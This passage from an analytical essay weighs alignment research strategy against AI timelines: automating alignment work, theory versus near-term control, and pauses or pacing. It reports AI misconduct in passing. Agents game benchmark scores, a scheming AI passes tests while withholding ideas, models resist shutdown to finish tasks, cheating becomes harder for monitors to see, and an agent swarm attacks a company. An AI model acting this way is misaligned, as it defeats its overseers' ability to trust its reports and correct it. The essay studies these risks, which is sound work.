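All these models need a probability for each date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord warns against replacing the whole distribution with one convenient year. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. She carries on as if it won't, because the experts agree that this is also credible. Ord expects many government ministers to treat AI forecasts the same way. They still have to prepare for the other credible dates, even though the evidence can't rule out the one they prefer.

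The same mistake is possible in the other direction. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He once thought he had no time to write another book, but now thinks this reasoning was weaker than it seemed. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next. These figures date from March 2026, before METR's assessment, and anyone who now shares Lifland's median of 2027 would have to discount a long project much more heavily.

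Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for an early arrival. He thinks people who already work on AI safety hedge strongly against it, and may even be betting on it, though he says it is hard to know how the whole field divides its effort. If he is right, their next unit of work may be worth more aimed at a late arrival, as it is in the example once early effort passes 2.5 units.

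A late arrival also calls for different work. Nine years before Ord wrote, nobody had built a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. By 2035 the main techniques and the leading companies may have changed again. Ord therefore recommends less enthusiasm for plans that depend on the details of today's world. For groundwork, this favours results that would hold for many kinds of network over tools that fit only the current kind.

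Mowshowitz wants plans that work whether superintelligence arrives early or late, but he has not seen any that could make a good outcome likely if somebody builds it in 2027. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, he doubts that work aimed at 2027 is tractable. If nothing researchers can do by then would help, extra effort is worth almost nothing, even if few people are working on the problem.

Mowshowitz's standard makes more sense for the whole field than for a single project. Few projects could meet it alone, since a theory that needs ten years can't also be ready next year. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord recommends that people specialise, with some preparing for an early arrival and others for a late one. One team can build deception tests for the models of 2027 while another works on a theory for 2036, as long as the whole field doesn't plan for a single year.

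## What can be left to AI systems

A theory that would take people until 2036 may not be worth starting if an AI system could produce it within a month in 2030. Bostrom made this argument in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He held that a discovery is worth only what the world gains by having it earlier. If machines will soon do philosophy and mathematics much better than people, most discoveries made today only bring a result forward by a few years. He suggested leaving the eternal questions to our successors and working to make it more likely that we have competent successors.

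Three dates decide whether a piece of groundwork can wait. Suppose people would finish it at date h, somebody needs it by date d, and AI systems could reliably produce it from date a. The human work is decisive only if

h ≤ d < a.

If people finish a piece of research after it is needed, they are too late. If AI systems could do it reliably before it is needed, people could have spent their time on something else. For example, a company might need a test for deception by 2030, which people could finish in 2029. If AI systems could write a reliable one in 2028, the human effort would add little. But nobody should rely on a deception test from an AI that may itself be deceptive, so AI systems are unlikely to be able to do this research reliably before it is needed. On Bostrom's argument, people can put off a great deal, but they still have to do the research that makes AI systems trustworthy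 enough to do the rest.

### Which problems can wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought work out when problems can't be left to later AI systems. They focus mostly on problems other than alignment, such as who will hold power and who will own resources in space. They agree that some work should wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for drugs without it today only helps patients in the years before then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they would like a few people to become experts in it.

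A problem can't be left to AI systems if it arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, someone might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and a later superintelligence wouldn't fix this because the same person would control it.

Some opportunities also close early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of space by around 2027. The last important space agreement has lasted nearly sixty years. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will share the benefits, since each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once the race is over, the winner will have no reason to sign.

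Other preparations take years, and superintelligence might not shorten them much. Treaties need negotiation, politicians serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn a subject well enough to make decisions about it. People can also make AI useful for a problem sooner by collecting the right data or writing down well-defined questions in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think gaining even a few months could matter enormously when everything else is moving fast.

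Alignment research can't be left to an aligned superintelligence, because it has to be done before one can exist. It is harder to say whether it can be left to AI systems that are not yet superintelligent, and the last two tests are the useful ones for that question. Somebody will have to judge what these systems produce, and it takes years to train such people. The systems will also need examples of good alignment research to learn from, and the field is too young to have many.

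### What makes research easy to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this middle stage in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It means AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people couldn't build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they might still manage it with an alignment MVP's help. They would not have to hand over the research entirely, because they could keep checking it as it came out.

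Carlsmith thinks this plan has a real chance, but it depends on knowing whether the research is any good. People can judge the work or the process that produced it. They can assess a textbook on string theory by reading it, or by looking at the professors' reputations and who reviewed their work. Most judgements mix the two. A detective believes a suspect's detailed alibi partly because he doubts the suspect could have invented it. A superintelligent suspect could have, so the same alibi should convince him much less. For the same reason, a paper that would be convincing from a trusted colleague is weaker evidence when it comes from an AI whose aims are unknown.

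How far people have to rely on the process depends on how well they can check the work.

| How people judge the work | Example from another field | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A score improves | Predicting text more accurately | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Experiments or proofs | Biology, mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden aim |
| Thinking and arguing | Philosophy | Deciding what an ideal reasoner should believe |

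Carlsmith calls work in the last row conceptual research. The label depends on how the work can be checked, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions. Logical induction qualifies despite its many proofs, because mathematicians can check that the method has the properties its inventors claim but can't prove whether those properties are the ones that matter for a trained network.

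Alignment research needs more of this kind of judgement than research that makes AI more capable, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers can make a model better at programming by training it, testing it and trying again, but they can't release a very capable model to find out whether it would betray its makers. They have to study safer substitutes, such as weaker models or simulated situations, and judge how well the results apply to the real case. People are bad at such judgements, and experiments usually correct them only after several mistakes.

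### Proofs

Research by AI systems has become easiest to trust in mathematics, because of a programming language called Lean. A small program checks every step of a proof written in Lean, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a model wrote the proof, or why.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models on unsolved mathematics problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and hard. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total, at a cost of more than $220,000. It was reliable on some problems, disproving one conjecture in all six attempts, but it failed every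 attempt at most of the others.

Within two months, by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The count includes solutions by humans as well as AI systems, but many came from a single OpenAI release. AI Impacts found that half of famous conjectures stay open for at least 117 years. At that rate, about one of the 68 problems would be solved every two and a half years. The first 17 were probably the easiest, so the rest may not be solved as quickly. Still, the historical record of human mathematicians is now a poor guide to how long a well-posed problem will stay open.

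On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that it had not made public. The Next Web reported that many of them came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the others. A reader can run the checker on a Lean proof today, but a mathematician has to go through an ordinary manuscript line by line, and checking hundreds of them will take many mathematicians. Translating them all into Lean may not be practical soon either. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because nobody had yet formalised an earlier result that the proof used.

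Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out in a report on ten earlier results from Astra. A related mistake about the importance of results embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025, when its vice president of science announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that other people had already published.

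AI systems could make a large difference to the parts of scientific groundwork that involve proving theorems. An AI system might now take only days to find a proof like Schapire's, which showed that weak learning methods can be turned into strong ones, and the proof checker Lean could confirm it. The system might also propose a definition of learning like Valiant's, but people would have to decide whether the definition captured anything important. Alignment researchers agree on few definitions, although their field has plenty of theorems that would be easy to trust.

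### Experiments with a score

The best result so far for automated alignment research comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could see what the others had tried, and they repeated this for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

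On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark would get 0.75. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these scores across the three to five benchmarks for each behaviour, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

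The best methods closed 26% of the gap for flattery, 96% for exploiting loopholes in a task, and somewhere in between for the other behaviours. They also helped with all ten behaviours on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents hadn't simply learned to pass particular tests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports a score of 85% for the agents on deception and 20% for the average human idea. This overstates the agents' lead, because it compares the best of about 150 attempts with the average of six. The agents' best method was only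 20% better than the best human one. The agents' main advantage was that they could see a score and try again, which the human researchers couldn't do, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

More surprisingly, when Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea, the agents did only about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour in computing, compared with $150 for a researcher. In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a problem closer to the one that superintelligence poses, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents outperformed human researchers there too.

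People can probably leave a good deal of practical alignment work to AI systems already, as long as somebody has first done the groundwork of building a trustworthy measure. If a deception benchmark misses a subtle form of lying, the agents will produce a model that scores well and still lies in that way. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too rare or too new for any benchmark to exist, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

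### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. An agent had six days to write a paper good enough for the same conference, with $3,000 of access to the model and money for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the paper.

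They rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents had done all the programming without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small data sets that they had made up or picked by hand, found little, and presented that as a substantial negative result. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished early, with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standard. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it failed in nearly all the same ways.

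Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues think bias can't explain such low scores, and they have released one of the papers so that others can judge it.

The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Current models can therefore recognise some bad research that they can't yet improve, which suggests this weakness might not last long. Better training could teach an agent to start again when a reviewer finds a serious fault.

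The two studies are consistent with each other. Chen and colleagues had defined success in advance, so their agents could try 150 things and keep the best. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves what would answer the question, and they did this badly. Conceptual groundwork would be even harder for them, since the questions in that study were ordinary ones about AI that experiments could settle. METR also found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is another reason for doubt.

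### The circularity objection

Relying on an AI's alignment research seems to require knowing that the AI isn't misleading anyone, which is a large part of what the research was supposed to establish. How much trust is needed depends on the kind of work. A Lean proof is valid even if a hostile system wrote it. A training method with a good score needs some trust, because the agent may have cheated. A new account of what deception is would need a great deal of trust.

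Carlsmith replies that the circle can be broken at the second kind of work. People can build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves, and they might likewise build one that does conceptual research without first doing most of that research. He is cautiously optimistic that more experiments of the kind researchers already run would be enough. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge the conceptual work. For example, researchers could insert a subtle mistake into a philosophical argument and test whether people who had missed it can find it with an AI's help. They could also train a model on easy physics problems, check whether it stays honest and competent on harder ones, and use the pattern to predict its behaviour on problems too hard for them to check.

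The physics comparison shows that the plan isn't logically circular, but it doesn't show that the plan works, because physicists can test an AI's theory against the world. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI trained to predict the results of today's honesty tests, in the hope that it becomes good at designing better ones, would learn about honesty only as far as today's tests measure it. They think a detailed understanding of how networks generalise could solve this problem. But that understanding is very close to the theory of what a trained network has learned, which is the groundwork that people hoped to leave to AI.

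Companies might also proceed in small steps, where people confirm that one generation of AI is safe, then use it to help assess a slightly more capable generation, and so on up to superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could fail even if no AI in the chain is trying to sabotage the research. Training rewards research that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Some will be unlike human mistakes. For example, an AI might save a test under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, and few people would think to check the file name.

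The mistakes are also likely to be related. Suppose that a new model starts with even odds of secretly working against its makers, and that each of ten papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of a hostile model falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on one assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the papers show nothing, the chance is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

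about fifty times as high, although no paper contains an error of its own. A chain of ten such assessments, each with an independent 5% chance of passing a hostile model, would get through safely only 60% of the time.

Anthropic's study has a mild version of this weakness. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code beforehand and confirmed the suspected cases afterwards, so any blind spot in the model would probably affect all three stages. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that they intended to cheat, which made them easier to catch, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do so.

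The difficulty is worse if an AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims. It could behave well in every test people use to predict its later conduct. It could also withhold its best ideas, and checking the papers it does produce won't reveal them. Carlsmith hopes that scheming won't arise in the systems people need, or that people will detect and prevent it. He also considers getting good research out of a scheming AI under strict supervision, but finds this "quite scary".

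Even if all of this works, it takes time. If automated researchers worked ten times as fast as people, which is about the labour uplift Cotra estimates for Anthropic, they would finish a ten-year programme in a year. In Davidson's simple model, superintelligence also arrives roughly a year after a superhuman AI researcher. The programme would only just fit, and only if the company gave it enough computing power from the first day, none of its experiments had to run for months, and people had already worked out how to tell whether the results were right.

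## Foundational research, near-term work or delay

People with similar forecasts have drawn very different conclusions about what to do. The researcher John Wentworth has kept working on theory. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked for a safety plan that companies could carry out by 2027. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up most of its research to campaign for a halt. By late 2026 some people who had prioritised research were also asking for more time to do it, though they disagreed about how much time and what to use it for.

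### Carrying on with theory

Wentworth explained his reasoning in "The Plan", a December 2021 post, and has written several updates since. He thinks alignment researchers are confused about basic questions, such as what it means for a system to have a goal or a concept, and that practical methods will fall short until somebody clears up the confusion. In 2021 his median estimate for AGI was 10 to 15 years away, and he gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time. He added that his strategy wouldn't change much unless timelines shrank to about 18 to 24 months.

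Much of his work is about concepts. An AI can protect a diamond only if something inside it corresponds to what people mean by "diamond". Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell look for concepts that any competent reasoner should arrive at. Take some observations X₁ to Xₙ and a candidate concept Λ. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Once you know Λ, the observations carry no further information about one another, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
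- You can still work out Λ almost exactly after leaving out any one observation.

The bias of a loaded die meets both conditions if the observations are a thousand rolls. If you know the bias, one roll doesn't help you predict another, and 999 rolls reveal the bias about as well as 1,000 do. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two reasoners make the same predictions and each has a natural latent for the same observations, each latent can be worked out approximately from the other. If trained networks organise their knowledge this way, researchers could look for a human concept inside a network and know when they had found it. The theorem doesn't establish that they do, and most everyday concepts fit the conditions less neatly than a die's bias does.

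At the end of 2024 Wentworth thought the date depended on whether models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, could soon improve themselves. He expected it to take two or three years if they could and about ten if they couldn't. On the shorter timeline, people would have to leave much of alignment research to AI, and he thought the main obstacle would be people's own poor understanding of the problem. He therefore had reason to do much the same research either way.

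This is a good reason to want more understanding, but it doesn't make a slow programme finish sooner. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is 2027, less than 18 months away, so by Wentworth's own rule anyone who accepts that forecast should change strategy now.

Paul Christiano accepts a date almost as near and still runs a theory programme. He used to lead alignment at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, and in 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In ARC's first problem, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief covers the camera with a photograph of it. The people who rate the AI's answers see a diamond on the screen, so they reward the AI for reporting that all is well, even if it has worked out from other evidence that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a training method that would make the AI report what it knows.

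ARC now tries to predict a network's behaviour from its weights, without running it on many examples. Suppose a model would sabotage its user on one input in a billion. Someone who tests it on a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a company might run the model billions of times. An estimate based on the network's structure could reveal the danger before anyone sees the model sabotage a user. In 2025 ARC set itself the target of making such estimates at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computing power. Its published work so far deals with networks far smaller than a commercial language model.

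Rob Wiblin introduces Christiano's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a transcript of three lectures, by describing ARC's research as a backup in case today's alignment methods completely fail. A backup makes sense because Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Christiano hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026).

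The backup may not be ready in time. In the same interview, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. But an unfinished programme could still be useful if it has turned a vague worry into a problem that a computer can score. ARC's target has this advantage over most theory, because anyone can compare an estimate with the result of a very large sample. If automated researchers arrive in 2027, they could take over a problem in this form far more easily than the question of what it means for a system to have a goal.

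Christiano no longer relies on theory alone. In September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, where he helps oversee safety. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He didn't think the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could make a significant difference.

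### Work on the models that exist

In his January 2025 post "What's the short timeline plan?", Hobbhahn thought it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. He imagined a company that believed this, promised to follow his advice, and would accept a delay of at most three months. His minimum aims for that company were that nobody could steal the model's weights and that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research would not be scheming successfully against its makers.

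Most of Hobbhahn's measures follow from the second aim. He wanted companies to keep training models that write out their reasoning in readable language, so that a monitor can look for signs of bad intentions. He also wanted them to prepare for models whose written reasoning can't be trusted, by limiting what a hostile model could do and checking its actions, and to develop much better tests for scheming. He still wanted some people to work on interpretability and on methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, but put this work in a second tier because he didn't want the plan to depend on breakthroughs.

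He found earlier lists too thin for the stakes. One was *The Checklist* (2024) by Sam Bowman, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Bowman wrote that staying close to the frontier was perhaps the top priority for the first phase, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding, because safety researchers need access to the best models. This argument is reasonable for any one company, but if every company follows it, they all have to keep up with one another, which leaves less time for the safety research it was meant to help.

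Another objection is that near-term methods may fail as models improve. Christiano points out that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would then find less and less cheating, even though the model was no more honest. The forum post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* describes a strategy of reaching roughly human-level AI first, using it for alignment research, and checking strong models with weaker ones. It argues that this strategy leaves too little room for work on conceptual questions that experiments can't settle. Hobbhahn would presumably answer that a plan for 2027 has to use what people can build by 2027. His methods only have to work until AI systems can help develop better ones, which is a lower standard than controlling superintelligence.

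Google DeepMind's interpretability team also turned to nearer-term work, but forecast dates influenced that decision less. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and his colleagues announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now pick a problem that matters for safety, set up a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. Earlier that year they had tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages with sparse autoencoders, the technique Anthropic used to find millions of concepts in a model. A much simpler statistical classifier worked better, so they gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

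Sometimes the simplest method is enough to explain a model's behavior. Researchers found that models would interfere with a shutdown to finish a task, which looked like self-preservation. Nanda's team read the reasoning that Google's Gemini had written, then changed the instructions. When they told the model plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, it stopped resisting. They concluded that it had mostly been confused about which instruction to follow.

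The team changed direction mainly because results were disappointing and newer models do more things worth explaining. Short timelines strengthen the case for the change, since a tool that takes ten years to mature won't help with a system built in three. But someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 also has reason to drop a complicated tool that works less well than a simple one. A move away from foundational research therefore doesn't always mean that the people involved have come to expect superintelligence sooner.

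### From theory to a campaign for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent longer on theory than any other organisation in the field. It began in 2000, and logical induction is among its best-known results. In 2017 it started a new line of research, most of which it kept private. At the end of 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

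In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published a new strategy that put policy first, public communication second and research third. The institute now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until scientific understanding has changed drastically. Bourgon made the change because he thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent catastrophe. The researchers who worked on the theory of agents left later that year.

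The institute's leaders have never claimed to know when superintelligence will arrive. They changed course mostly because they had come to think the science would take so long that a few years either way made little difference. The completion test supports their view for groundwork as hard as a famous mathematical conjecture, which would probably be finished too late even with a median forecast of 2045.

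In November 2025 the institute's governance researchers published a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2022. It would also require owners to register any cluster with more capacity than 16 leading Nvidia chips. A halt that strict would have to last a long time to be worth it. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested using the time to make people more intelligent through biology, so that better scientists could solve alignment. Their plan would make almost any groundwork possible, but it would take decades.

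The main objection to the institute's choice is that few people can do this kind of theory, while many can campaign. A halt would also achieve little if nobody were left to do the research it was meant to make possible. The institute could reply that a halt has to be arranged before people lose control of AI, and that researchers can return to theory once it is in place.

### Asking for more time

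In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) separates three abilities that developers need: making new AI safely, judging how risky the next step is, and holding back when it is too risky. All proposals for delay concern the third. Delay is valuable mostly if people use it to improve the other two.

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They argued that the world might need "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026) to deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise AI more closely. They asked for the ability to slow down, rather than for a slowdown itself. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz says he thinks most of them want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do, and object only to the far greater speed that automated research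 might bring. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not fitting it with a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

The most ambitious proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published the same summer. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by agreeing on a slowdown that each can verify, and companies in several countries scale up gradually. Kokotajlo told Axios that the companies should be open about everything except the model weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

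Ten years would be enough for most kinds of groundwork that have reached practical use after a focused effort. Openness would also help, because independent scientists could repeat a company's safety experiments and use its methods. But openness would also spread the methods for making AI more capable, so a country that broke the agreement could catch up more easily.

Amodei (2026) makes a much smaller request in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote in September that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

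He also explained that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because nobody then had a good plan for the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or to act on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn from their failures. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment.

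This makes sense for research that needs capable models, such as tests for deception, but less sense for theory. Garrabrant and his colleagues developed logical induction without a language model, and ten more years of theoretical work would have been as useful starting in 2023 as starting in 2026. Amodei is in effect assuming that the missing groundwork is mostly experimental.

The November calls were more urgent. Lifland and colleagues wanted an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they thought companies were not on track to align an SAR. Christiano wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their weights and research secrets. He thought stopping later might be impossible, because a company that noticed something wrong in the middle of an intelligence explosion could hold back only if nobody else had a copy. He put the risk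 of AI taking over within the next year at around 10%, and much higher if companies went ahead at full speed.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but proposed laws to slow AI down. Regulators could block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless their safeguards had improved to match. Developers would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) puts the initial waiting period at 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work.

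Anthropic has already delayed the first and largest stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help with capabilities research, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026). More than 100 employees are moving from capabilities work to alignment and security. Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

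### What the extra time would pay for

The completion test can give a rough idea of what each delay is worth. Suppose that a delay guarantees D years without superintelligence, after which the deadline has the same chance of arriving each year as it would have had without the delay. A programme of L years then finishes in time with probability

2^(−(L − D)/m),

where m is the original median in years, or with certainty if L is no longer than D.

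| Guaranteed delay | 2-year programme, 2027 median | 5-year programme, 2027 median | 5-year programme, 2032 median | 10-year programme, 2032 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 3% | 56% | 31% |
| Six weeks | 27% | 3% | 57% | 32% |
| Two years | 100% | 13% | 71% | 40% |
| Ten years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For someone who expects the deadline in 2027, Amodei's extra two years would greatly help a two-year programme but make little difference to a five-year one. Two years is long enough to build and check a good set of deception tests and to use interpretability on many more models, but probably too short to develop a theory that predicts how a network will behave in untested situations.

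Anthropic's six weeks make little difference to the figures in the table, and the company is using them mostly for work other than alignment research. La Nación reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security faults. Better security is worth having, and Christiano would put it first, but it does not improve the understanding of alignment.

The waiting period could allow more groundwork than its length suggests. If a new model makes safety researchers ten times as productive, which is Cotra's estimate of the present labour uplift at Anthropic, then a wait of 60 to 90 days would give each researcher the equivalent of 600 to 900 days of work. The 14-day wait would give them 140. Over several generations of models, safety researchers could gain the equivalent of years of work that capabilities researchers would not. These are upper limits, because many experiments take the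 same time however fast the researchers work. Researchers would also have to be careful about trusting the newest model's research, because people have had the least time to check that model.

Only *AI 2040* and the institute's proposed halt allow enough time for long theoretical programmes, but a long delay is harder to sustain. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and a 10% yearly chance reduces that to 35%. A collapse could also be worse than an ordinary deadline, because countries that had kept building chips might then scale up very quickly. This is one reason to prefer research that produces useful results every year, even under a ten-year plan.

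The agreement would also have to start in time. In the scenario, governments have until the end of the decade, but the group that wrote it now expects an SAR in 2027. A reader of the announcement noticed that the plan assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. That could be a year too late if the group's newest forecast is right.

### Rivals, theft and enforcement

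Amodei rejects a pause mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An American company that stopped alone would give up its influence on safety, and if all American companies stopped, China might take the lead. He would limit this danger by tightening controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres, and then use part of the resulting lead to develop AI more slowly.

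In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees with those measures but thinks the American lead is large enough for a longer pause. He wants Amodei to answer the simpler question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If it wouldn't be, China isn't the real objection. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or would notice in time if it couldn't.

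Christiano and Lifland's group argue that racing ahead without good security is the quickest way for the United States to lose its lead over China. If American companies build superintelligence before they can protect it, China may steal it, or at least learn how to train it. Both countries would then have the same dangerous system, and neither could risk stopping. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), thinks people worry far too much about China catching up by its own efforts, but he takes theft seriously. He doubts anyone could keep a state from stealing the weights of a model that runs on several large cloud services, and he thinks even a model kept inside one company would be hard to protect.

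Everyone who wants a long delay needs a way to catch cheats. A blogger who writes as josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that a slowdown by one country alone won't work, so the two have to be able to check on each other. The difficulty is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a country gains B from racing in secret and loses C if the other finds out with probability q. It will keep its promise only if

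q × C > (1 − q) × B.

If a country would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching it to deter it. If the gain is four times the loss, they need a chance of more than 80%. A country that believed the winner of the race would control the world would see the gain as much larger than the loss. A country that believed the winner would probably lose control of its own AI might see no gain, so persuading governments of the danger matters as much as the inspections.

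Some kinds of slowdown are also much easier to inspect. A very large training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors have a good chance of noticing. Christiano's pause on better algorithms would be harder to check, since a few people with a modest number of chips can develop a better algorithm. A hidden project would also be more dangerous under a strict halt than under the slowdown in *AI 2040*. A secret stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage while everyone else continues slowly, but it might be decisive if the rest of the world had dismantled its AI industry.

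Amodei wants AI companies to give outside evaluators access like that of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this, but Mowshowitz reports that the access falls short because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets. Without better access, outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping to a limit on algorithms.

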